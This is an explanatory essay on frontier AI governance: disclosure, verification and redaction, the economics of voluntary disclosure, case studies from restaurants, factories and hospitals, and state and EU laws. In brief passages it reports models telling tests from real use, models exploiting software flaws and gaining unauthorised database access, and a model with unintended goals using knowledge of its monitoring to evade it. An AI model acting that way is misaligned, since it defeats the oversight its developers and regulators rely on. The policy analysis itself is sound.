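# Disclosure, verification and secrecy in the governance of frontier AI

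## What do frontier AI developers know that outsiders do not?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer expert-level questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. These companies know things about their models that almost nobody else does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which over 100 experts contributed, gives the main examples: what data the company used for training, what safety problems arose during development, and how the models did on the company's own tests. One way to govern frontier AI is to make the companies disclose some of this information, have outsiders check it, or restrict who may learn it.

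Definitions of the frontier differ. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it as systems at or slightly beyond the current cutting edge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Legislators use computation instead. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year counts as "large" and has additional obligations, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Computation is easier to measure than capability, but it is only a proxy. Developers now also improve their models by using more computation each time someone uses them, and Bengio and colleagues warn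 that a training threshold may miss this.

### From training to release

A model passes through several stages before the public sees it. Developers first collect and filter a very large body of data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train the model, running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months while it learns patterns from the data. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its neural network. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model without paying for its development, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. In post-training, developers refine the model on chosen examples and reward the outputs they want, testing it between rounds until they are satisfied with the results. Finally, they build software around the model, such as a chat interface and filters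 that block harmful requests.

The first users of a frontier model are often the developer's own staff. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. An internally deployed model is already doing real work, and it may do so under looser rules than any customer's version. Companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and an internal system may be able to read proprietary code or launch training runs. The primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the world's most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that build them.

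*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work at the company, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even when customers can use it too. If the term covered only models that nobody outside can use, a company that put a model on sale would remove its own heaviest use of that model from the category.

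Internal use is also hard to see. Users complain about a released model, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model produces no such signals, so outsiders learn little beyond what the company decides to tell them.

Developers can also release a model to some users and not others. Anthropic explained in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document a company publishes about a model's uses, limits and test results) that it had decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. It gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work and published the test findings. Anthropic later released a newer model in two forms, described in its system card. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity,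 while Claude Mythos 5 is the version without those safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. Members of the public who test Fable 5 therefore learn only indirectly what Mythos 5 can do.

### The kinds of information

Customers want to know a model's capabilities so they can decide whether to buy it. Governments have a different reason. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that officials who want to restrain a dangerous model have to know about it before it is built, or at least before it is released, and that they should watch progress in automating AI research most closely. Unless companies report what they are developing, one could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew of it. Published products are a poor guide because the leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell.

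Safety test results record what a model did when testers tried to get something harmful out of it or watched for deceptive behaviour. Regulators and auditors want them to judge whether a decision to release was reasonable, but they can't judge much from a score alone. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or lets a reader tell whether the company softened or left out bad findings. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so even the company may not be able to tell from a good result how the model will behave in real use.

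Incidents are events in which something went wrong, such as a theft of model weights or a model acting outside its developer's control. Regulators want to know about them so they can respond and spot patterns, and other developers want to avoid the same failures. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

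Information about safeguards and security covers filters, monitoring systems, access rules and protection against theft. Business customers and insurers want assurance that these measures work, but attackers also want the details of how they work. Charnock and colleagues add that the models themselves might exploit such details. A model with goals its developer did not intend could use a description of the monitoring to get around it.

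A developer's compute use is how much computing power it has and what it does with it. If a company shifted a large share of its computing power from customers to its own internal models, a government would see a sign that the company is automating its research. Competitors could instead infer that a new training run has begun, and Charnock and colleagues worry that this would make rivals feel compelled to speed up their own work.

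Training methods include the data, the algorithms and the many small choices that make one training run better than another. Rivals want all of these, while safety researchers are more interested in the data, because data shape how a model behaves. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. They accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep data private, including intellectual property and security, but add that secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

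A thief would want the model weights most, since a stolen copy can run on the thief's own machines, without the developer's filters and monitoring. An auditor may also need to examine the weights to see how the model produces its answers, though this doesn't necessarily require taking a copy away. Even if the weights are secure, another developer can reproduce some of the model's ability through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

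### One test result and its audiences

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), who have decades of experience with corporate sustainability reporting, start from the decisions readers have to make. Investors decide where to put capital, governments decide on rules and enforcement, and civil society groups need to know how a company affects people so they can argue on their behalf. Benchmark scores may help a researcher or a customer and mean very little to an investor. They conclude that no single report can satisfy everyone.

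Some people who seek information about frontier AI have a legitimate use for it, but there are others whom developers would rather not inform, including rival companies and hostile actors such as criminal groups and foreign intelligence services. Auditors read confidential material so that other people can rely on their conclusions without seeing it.

The result of a dangerous-capability test shows how these interests conflict. OpenAI grades its models under its Preparedness Framework, its own document on severe risks. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra, an unreleased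 model, had done well enough in preliminary tests that it could not rule out Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards during development and before release.

Each audience could use that information differently. A customer who runs an electricity grid has a reason to patch its systems quickly, and perhaps to ask for the model's help. A regulator learns that a product about to go on sale deserves attention, an auditor learns which safeguards to test hardest, and the public gets a better idea of the risk it faces. But a rival also learns that the capability is within reach and that OpenAI already has it, and a criminal group learns which model is worth stealing or tricking.

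The harm from disclosure depends on how much detail is published. The bare verdict gives an attacker little to work with, but the attacks that the model wrote during testing, or the tools and prompts that drew them out, could be directly useful. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already hold back parts of their analysis of chemical, biological and nuclear threats for this reason. OpenAI published its verdict on Astra but restricted access to the capability. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that the strongest cyber functions would stay with a small group of trusted testers while the model went to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for the release also mentions stricter isolation of internal systems and encryption of checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save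 during training. Outsiders can learn from this that the measures exist, but they would need far more detail to judge how well they work.

### Disclosure, verification and concealment

Disclosure means giving information to anyone outside the company, whether in a public report or a confidential filing with a regulator. Verification means that someone other than the developer checks whether the developer's claim is true. Brundage and colleagues distinguish this from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or company whether or not anyone has made a claim about them. The audits they propose do both. Concealment means withholding information, whether by the developer's choice or on a government's orders.

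Disclosure, verification and secrecy can all influence what a developer does. A company that has to publish its test results must consider how customers and legislators will react, and one that expects an inspection has a reason to fix problems beforehand. Much of the effect of secrecy is on other people, because it can keep a method from attackers or keep rivals from learning something that would make them speed up. Secrecy also affects the developer when a government restricts what the company may publish or sell, because the restriction changes what a new capability is worth.

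Disclosure depends on verification, because a company may be mistaken or lying, and it has commercial reasons to judge its own work generously. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Often the problem is only that a commitment is vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that says it "aims to" tell governments about a model posing a serious unmitigated risk, and that this "may" include evaluation results and mitigation plans. The assessment reasonably marked the company down for this wording, since it would be very hard to show that the company had broken such a promise.

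Outsiders can check a company only if they have access to what it withholds. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Someone with only the published documents could hardly have done the same. But a company will open its systems only if it expects its secrets to be kept, so checks usually come with confidentiality terms. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies already share sensitive material on such terms with financial auditors and potential buyers.

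Redactions may need checking, because outsiders can't tell whether they hide dangerous details or embarrassing ones. Anthropic redacted part of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview but made the missing passages available to its technical staff, including an internal Stress-Testing Team, and promised to show them to some external reviewers. It said it would ask all of these reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. Oversight of internal models can become circular, because regulators need to know that a system exists before they can ask about it, and Kwon and Casper point out that often only oversight could compel a company to tell them.

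### Standards, incentives and evidence

Knowing about a danger doesn't remove it, so information has to be part of a larger scheme. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, offers a simple one in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*. He argues that governing frontier AI requires an agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough", reasons for companies to meet that standard, and grounds for everyone else to believe that they do. Limits on contaminants in food are standards in his sense. For incentives, he would prefer federal fines in the United States, though he also lists insurance premiums, procurement rules and investors' due diligence. He doesn't claim that the scheme is complete. It leaves out, for instance, technical work on safety and ways of identifying the leading developers.

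Disclosure and verification belong under evidence, where Brundage's headings are transparency by the company, assessment by outsiders who won't take the company's word, and protection for whistleblowers. If that protection lets employees report flagrant violations safely and none do, outsiders have somewhat better reason to think that no such violations have occurred.

The scheme also helps show why evidence alone is not enough. A candid report of a model's failures may change nothing if no standard prohibits those failures and nobody loses money over them. Fines without evidence would fall mainly on the companies honest enough to admit a breach. Brundage therefore wants the law to reward honest reporting of mistakes as well as punish violations.

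Writing the standards also takes evidence, and those for frontier AI are currently far less settled than those for aircraft or food. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, as a way to ease this dilemma. In their account, companies hold most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims. Kwon and Casper, however, examined the law in January 2026 and found no independent verification mechanism in it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful about the design, but they too say that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

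## How can disclosure change what a developer does?

A published safety report changes a developer's conduct only if somebody reads it and acts on it, and the developer then responds. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) drew this sequence from a study of eighteen transparency policies, a category that includes nutrition labels, school report cards and company accounts. The book's chapter *Toward Collaborative Transparency* calls the sequence the "action cycle". When it works, a government makes companies publish information, people use it when they choose, and companies notice the change in their business and improve.

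The cycle can break at publication. Fung and colleagues found that companies often published information that was incomplete or of no use to the people who had to make decisions. The cycle can also break with the readers who, according to Fung and colleagues, must care about the information (value), get it in a form and at a time that suits their decision (compatibility), and understand it (comprehension). Disclosure for American home loans fails on comprehension. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), borrowers face 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm them and do little to curb predatory lending. Readers who do understand the information may still have no alternative. If every model that writes good news copy learned from copyrighted articles, a customer who objects to that has no good model to switch to.

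Finally, the company may respond in a way that works against the rule's purpose. When US food makers had to declare sesame, an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient. Shen and colleagues explain that a maker runs less risk of a penalty by over-reporting sesame than by missing it. People with the allergy then had fewer foods to choose from.

The way information is presented can make a large difference to its effect. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a collaboration with Yelp and the City of San Francisco to post restaurants' hygiene scores on the review site. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. The researchers then added an alert that appeared only on the pages of the worst restaurants, and intentions fell by a further 9%. Restaurants that carried an alert also became less likely to earn a second one, so in this case disclosure seems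 to have influenced customers and, in turn, led restaurants to improve their hygiene. A safety score deep inside a long system card probably has less effect than the same score next to the model's price.

### When silence looks like bad news

If buyers care about safety, developers with good safety results have an incentive to publish them even if no law requires it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that this incentive can extend to almost all sellers.

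Suppose three developers have safety scores of 30, 60 and 90, which anyone can verify once they are published. Buyers know the range of scores but not who has which, so they value a silent developer at the average of all the silent ones. At first nobody discloses, and buyers value each developer at 60. The developer with 90 therefore gains by publishing its score. The average of the two silent developers then falls to 45, so the developer with 60 gains by publishing too. Buyers can now infer that the last developer has a score of 30 even if it publishes nothing, because only the developer with the worst score would still be silent. Economists call this process unraveling.

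This process depends on disclosure being free. If publishing a score costs 20 in audit fees, staff time and whatever rivals learn from it, the developer with a score of 90 still publishes, because it gains 30. But the developer with 60 would raise its value by only 15, from 45 to 60, so it stays silent and the process stops. Buyers then value the developers with 30 and 60 equally, at 45, which overvalues the first by 15 and gives the second no reward for being twice as safe.

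Buyers also have to treat silence as a bad sign, which it sometimes isn't. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of restaurants that could choose whether to display their hygiene grades, found that the better A restaurants tended not to. Those that did were the weaker As and the stronger Bs, which wanted to stand out from the rest. The study interprets the silence of the best restaurants as a "countersignal", a way of showing that they have no need to boast. A frontier developer with an excellent reputation could stay silent for the same reason, and buyers would then find it harder to identify worse developers by their silence.

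### The incentive not to test

Unraveling also requires buyers to know that a silent developer is withholding information. In 1985, the accounting scholar Ronald Dye examined what happens when a firm may have no information to report. Silence then has a possible innocent explanation, so firms with bad news can stay silent without revealing that they have it.

Suppose the same scores of 30, 60 and 90 are equally common, disclosure is free, and half of all developers never ran the test. Buyers can't distinguish these developers from those that ran it and hid a 30. Three quarters of the silent developers have no result and true scores that average 60, while the other quarter are hiding a 30. Buyers therefore value a silent developer's model at 52.5. A developer with a 60 does better to publish, but one with a 30 gains 22.5 by staying silent.

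A law that makes developers publish whatever results they have would reveal the 30s they now hide, but it would also remove the gain from testing. Without the law, a developer that tests can publish a 60 or a 90 and withhold a 30. This is worth 67.5 on average, against 52.5 for a developer that doesn't test, so testing brings a gain of 15. With the law, only untested developers are silent, and buyers value them at 60. A developer that tests must publish whatever it finds, which is also worth 60 on average, so even a cheap test is a net loss. A developer whose staff already suspect a 30 has a much stronger reason not to test.

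Buyers might respond by distrusting any developer that hasn't tested, and if they knew that the test was cheap and easy, the unraveling would start again. But outsiders rarely know whether a test for dangerous capabilities is cheap and easy. They may not even know that it exists, and a developer can plausibly say that the science is immature or that it ran out of time before release.

The remedy is to require developers to test as well as publish. If every developer must have a result by a certain date, a missing result is itself a violation, which a regulator can spot without knowing anything about the model. The requirement has to specify the test fairly closely, though, or a developer will choose one it expects to pass. It also matters who runs the test and who pays them.

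### What happened to restaurants, factories and hospitals

Restaurants in Los Angeles County are under something close to a duty to test, because county inspectors visit all of them at random times. In December 1997, a month after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection results as a letter grade in the window. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) studied the effect of the grades using records of every inspection from 1996 to 1998, hospital admissions across California, and sales-tax data on the quarterly revenue of 13,544 restaurants.

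Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue had no relation to its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in about 5% more than those with a B. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%, and the improvement seems to have continued. The Transparency Policy Project, run by Fung, Graham and Weil, reports that the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003. Some cities in the county adopted the rule late, so for a while restaurants there received a card but could choose whether to display it. Jin and Leslie found that the effect on hygiene differed only slightly between these restaurants and those required to display their cards. This looks like unraveling, although they caution that the restaurants may have expected display to become mandatory soon.

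Higher scores could just mean that inspectors had become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions and estimated that the cards had reduced those for foodborne illness by 20%. This became one of the best-known results in research on disclosure. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the study came out, and that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates it identified. The paper adds that Fung, Graham and Weil also relied on the finding, and treated the Los Angeles grades as the model of a successful transparency policy.

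Ho and colleagues came to doubt the finding while planning a randomised trial of grading around Seattle. They had wanted to use hospital admissions as a main outcome, but admissions varied so much that even a 20% effect would have been hard to detect. When they extended the California data to cover 1983 to 2009, they found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began and was fading as the cards went up. The outbreak's main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. In 1998, salmonella rates fell by about 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

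Their statistical argument concerns what to compare Los Angeles with. The ideal estimate subtracts two kinds of background change:

effect = (ΔF in Los Angeles − ΔF elsewhere) − (ΔD in Los Angeles − ΔD elsewhere)

Here ΔF is the change in the logarithm of admissions for foodborne illness, and ΔD is the same for other digestive disorders, which dirty kitchens shouldn't affect. With the rest of Southern California as "elsewhere", log foodborne admissions fell by 0.19 in both places, log admissions for other digestive disorders rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere, and the estimated effect is close to zero. Jin and Leslie's original equation had no term to let the two kinds of illness follow different trends in the comparison area, and on the same data it gives an estimate of −0.28, an apparent fall of about a quarter. It also gives a similar apparent fall in the other Southern California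 counties, although none of them changed its grading policy in those years.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, stood by their conclusion. They found that the decline in Los Angeles was pronounced compared with central and northern California, but statistically insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too, but Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them. The outbreak seems the better explanation, though this doesn't prove that grading had no effect on health. Ho and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier version of their work that better designs lack the power to detect even substantial effects, and they did not dispute the findings on scores and revenue. The evidence that restaurants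 and diners responded to the grades is therefore still good, but the claim that fewer people fell ill is unproven.

The US Toxics Release Inventory has a similar weakness at the last step. A 1986 law requires manufacturing plants above a certain size to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures. Reported releases fell by nearly half in roughly the first decade. James Hamilton estimated in *Pollution as News* (1995) that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. But the law applied to the whole country at once, which left no obvious comparison group, and other pollution rules became stricter during the same period. The law also let plants estimate their releases without taking new measurements, so some of the reported fall may not have been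 real.

Hospital report cards are a disclosure policy that changed conduct and apparently did harm. New York began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery by hospital in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992 with figures for both hospitals and surgeons. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, point out that a surgeon still knows more about a patient than the adjustment captures, and so can improve a rating by declining patients who look likely to die.

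Earlier studies had looked at people who had bypass surgery and found that fewer of them died. Dranove and colleagues instead followed all elderly Medicare patients who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little say over who is in that group. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. Relative to those states, bypass patients became about 4 to 5% less ill, measured by their hospital use in the year before surgery. The share of heart-attack patients who had a bypass rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, and the whole increase was among healthier patients. Among patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 points on a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points on a base of 5.5%.

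One clear benefit of the cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the policy reduced welfare overall, though they warn that their data cover at most its first four years, too short a time to see poor surgeons leave or hospitals improve. In the same data, the death rate among bypass patients fell by about one percentage point, which on its own would have made the policy look like a success. A rule that scored only released AI models would let developers avoid bad scores in a similar way, by keeping the worst-scoring model for internal use.

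### Three fallacies about disclosure

Shen and colleagues examined laws that make AI developers disclose their training data, and identified three mistakes in them, which they call the specification gap, the enforcement gap and the impact gap. Their subject is narrower than frontier safety, but other industries offer a way to test how widely their argument applies.

The specification gap is the gap between what a law is supposed to achieve and the information it requires. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book needs to be able to search the training data for it, and Shen and colleagues found no law that gives her this right. California's law on training data, AB 2013, requires only a general account. Amendments to the bill reduced "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and let developers give the number of data points as a range. New York's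 hospital report cards, by contrast, were detailed and clinically informed, but they described the patients whom surgeons had accepted, when the aim was better care for everyone with heart disease. More detail would not have helped much unless it also covered the people turned away.

The enforcement gap arises when nobody checks what companies publish. Advocates of AI transparency like to cite nutrition labels, which Shen and colleagues consider a poor model. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped this sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any agency. The state law that would probably apply caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, while an honest statement about copyrighted data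 could lead to a far more expensive lawsuit, so a developer might sensibly decide to risk the penalty.

The Los Angeles restaurant grades support this part of the argument, since county inspectors produced the scores rather than the restaurants. The toxics inventory fits less well, because it moved share prices even though it relied on companies' own estimates. Weakly checked figures can therefore influence people, but they don't show how much of the reported improvement was real. Enforcement isn't enough either, since hospital report cards fell short even though publication was compulsory and the states did the reporting themselves.

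The impact gap is the gap between publishing information and any useful change in conduct. Shen and colleagues attribute it to readers who can't understand the information, markets without real alternatives, and companies that comply in form only. Each of these breaks the action cycle. In cardiac surgery, however, report cards had a large effect in the wrong direction. A legislator who worries only that a disclosure rule will have no effect may overlook the possibility that developers will work hard to improve whatever the rule measures.

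Restaurants are also an unusually favourable case for disclosure. Los Angeles County had more than 20,000 of them, and a diner who chooses one with an A protects his own health. There are only a few frontier developers, and a company that buys the safest model is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by another model, so it has less reason to pay more for safety. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosure rules for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can interpret technical material for everyone else. For catastrophic risks, the readers most likely to change a developer's behaviour are probably those who can penalise it directly, such as regulators, insurers and investors.

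## What must developers disclose by law, and to whom?

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose how they manage severe risks. California's has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in stages from the same date. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The American laws mainly require developers to publish information, with some confidential reports to a state agency, while the European law requires them to send most of the detail to a regulator. None of these laws requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

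### Trust but verify

California adopted its law after its governor had rejected a stricter one. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and a way to fully shut down a model before they began training it, according to the summary on LegiPlex, a legislative database. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models instead. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify". Senator Scott Wiener, who was behind SB 1047, then expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow the report, according to his July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

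SB 53 responds to the evidence dilemma by letting each company choose its own safety measures but requiring it to publish those measures and its test results. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see the law as a first step that will mainly produce evidence for later policies.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law, does much more to support trust in developers than to verify what they say. A developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and report how far they were involved with each model, but it doesn't have to hire any. The state's main safeguard against dishonesty is a penalty for false statements, which depends on someone discovering that a statement was false.

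### What the states require

All three states set the threshold at 10^26 operations and cover only developers that have trained the model themselves or begun to train it. New York's law does not cover a business that only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

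The laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. If a model caused more than $1 billion in damage through bad engineering advice, that would fall outside the definition.

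Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework that covers ten subjects, including the capabilities they treat as dangerous, the protection of unreleased weights, and risks from internal use. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller company's report can contain little more than contact details, a release date, supported languages, and intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and it can put all of this in its system card.

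A model counts as released only when a third party can use it, so purely internal use triggers no public report. Large developers instead send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the company choose another reasonable schedule, but New York and Illinois require the agency's agreement. A company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, so the incentive not to test remains unless its own framework commits it to testing.

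Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California, but the definition is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the developer might therefore have no duty to tell the state until somebody was hurt.

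The deadlines for reporting incidents differ in length and in when they start. California allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't gain time by delaying a formal finding. Illinois has the same rule. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

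Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The public will instead get annual reports that combine and anonymise information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Since the laws cover only a handful of companies, the agencies may have to leave out much of the detail to keep those reports anonymous.

### The European approach

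The EU's AI Act (2024) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models and adds duties for those whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act goes further than the state laws because it requires companies to reduce the risk whatever they have promised.

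The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. Signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model, and give both to the European Commission's AI Office, largely without redactions. They publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable by criteria they set themselves.

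The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the type of harm. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, even if nobody has been hurt.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with over 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties for systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
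| Public information | Framework; transparency report for each released model | Same as California | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit report | Summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of the framework and model report where necessary |
| Confidential information | Internal-use summaries and incident reports, to the Office of Emergency Services | Same reports, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Same reports, to the state's emergency management agency; incident reports also to the attorney general | Technical documentation on request; under the Code, framework and model reports; incident reports, all to the AI Office |
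| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Under the Code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal requirements | Same as California | Same as California, but the auditor sees the full text | In public summaries, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
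| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

Summaries of Illinois's law disagree on when incident reporting starts. The National Law Review gives January 2028, but the statute applies that date only to the framework and the audit. The law firm Wilson Sonsini likewise says most provisions start in 2027.

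New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. A developer must name its contacts and main owners, and pay a share of the state's oversight costs. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so the state's disclosure rules could grow without a new vote in the legislature.

The American and European approaches differ most clearly on redaction. In California and New York, the company decides what to remove from a published document. It must describe the type of redaction and the reason for it, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Neither law requires it to send the original to the state, so officials initially have only the redacted version that the public sees.

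### How a promise becomes enforceable

Several developers published safety frameworks before any law required it. They could ignore or withdraw these frameworks with little risk beyond bad publicity. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The developer violates the law if it breaks that framework or makes a materially false statement about complying with it. New York and Illinois have the same rules.

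California's attorney general can now sue a developer for breaking its own framework, without showing that anyone was harmed or that the model was dangerous. For example, a developer might promise in its framework that an outside laboratory will repeat its biological-weapons tests before every release, then skip this step to meet a launch date. If its transparency report claimed that the laboratory had done the tests, that could be a further violation. The developer can defend a false statement by showing that it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time, but the law provides no such defence for breaking the framework itself.

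The company could have avoided the problem by promising only to "consider outside testing where appropriate". The law requires it to address each of the ten subjects but sets no minimum for what it must promise. It could even define a dangerous capability so narrowly that none of its models would ever meet the definition. New York requires slightly more, since a framework there must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. This makes it easier for the state to challenge a vague framework, but not one that describes weak commitments in detail.

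A developer can also weaken its promises later. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but the justification doesn't need anyone's approval. Journalists and rivals can compare the two versions, which may be enough to embarrass a company that depends on its reputation for safety. The law gives other companies a reason to promise less, because the state can sue them for breaking any specific commitment they make.

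The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The European limit rises with turnover, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. California's and New York's penalties for missing reports and false statements apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but neither state's law sets a fine for failing to do so.

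### The audit in Illinois

Illinois has added an independent check. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley describes this as a shift away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves. The Senate passed the law by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to *IL SB0315* (2026) on the bill tracker LegiScan.

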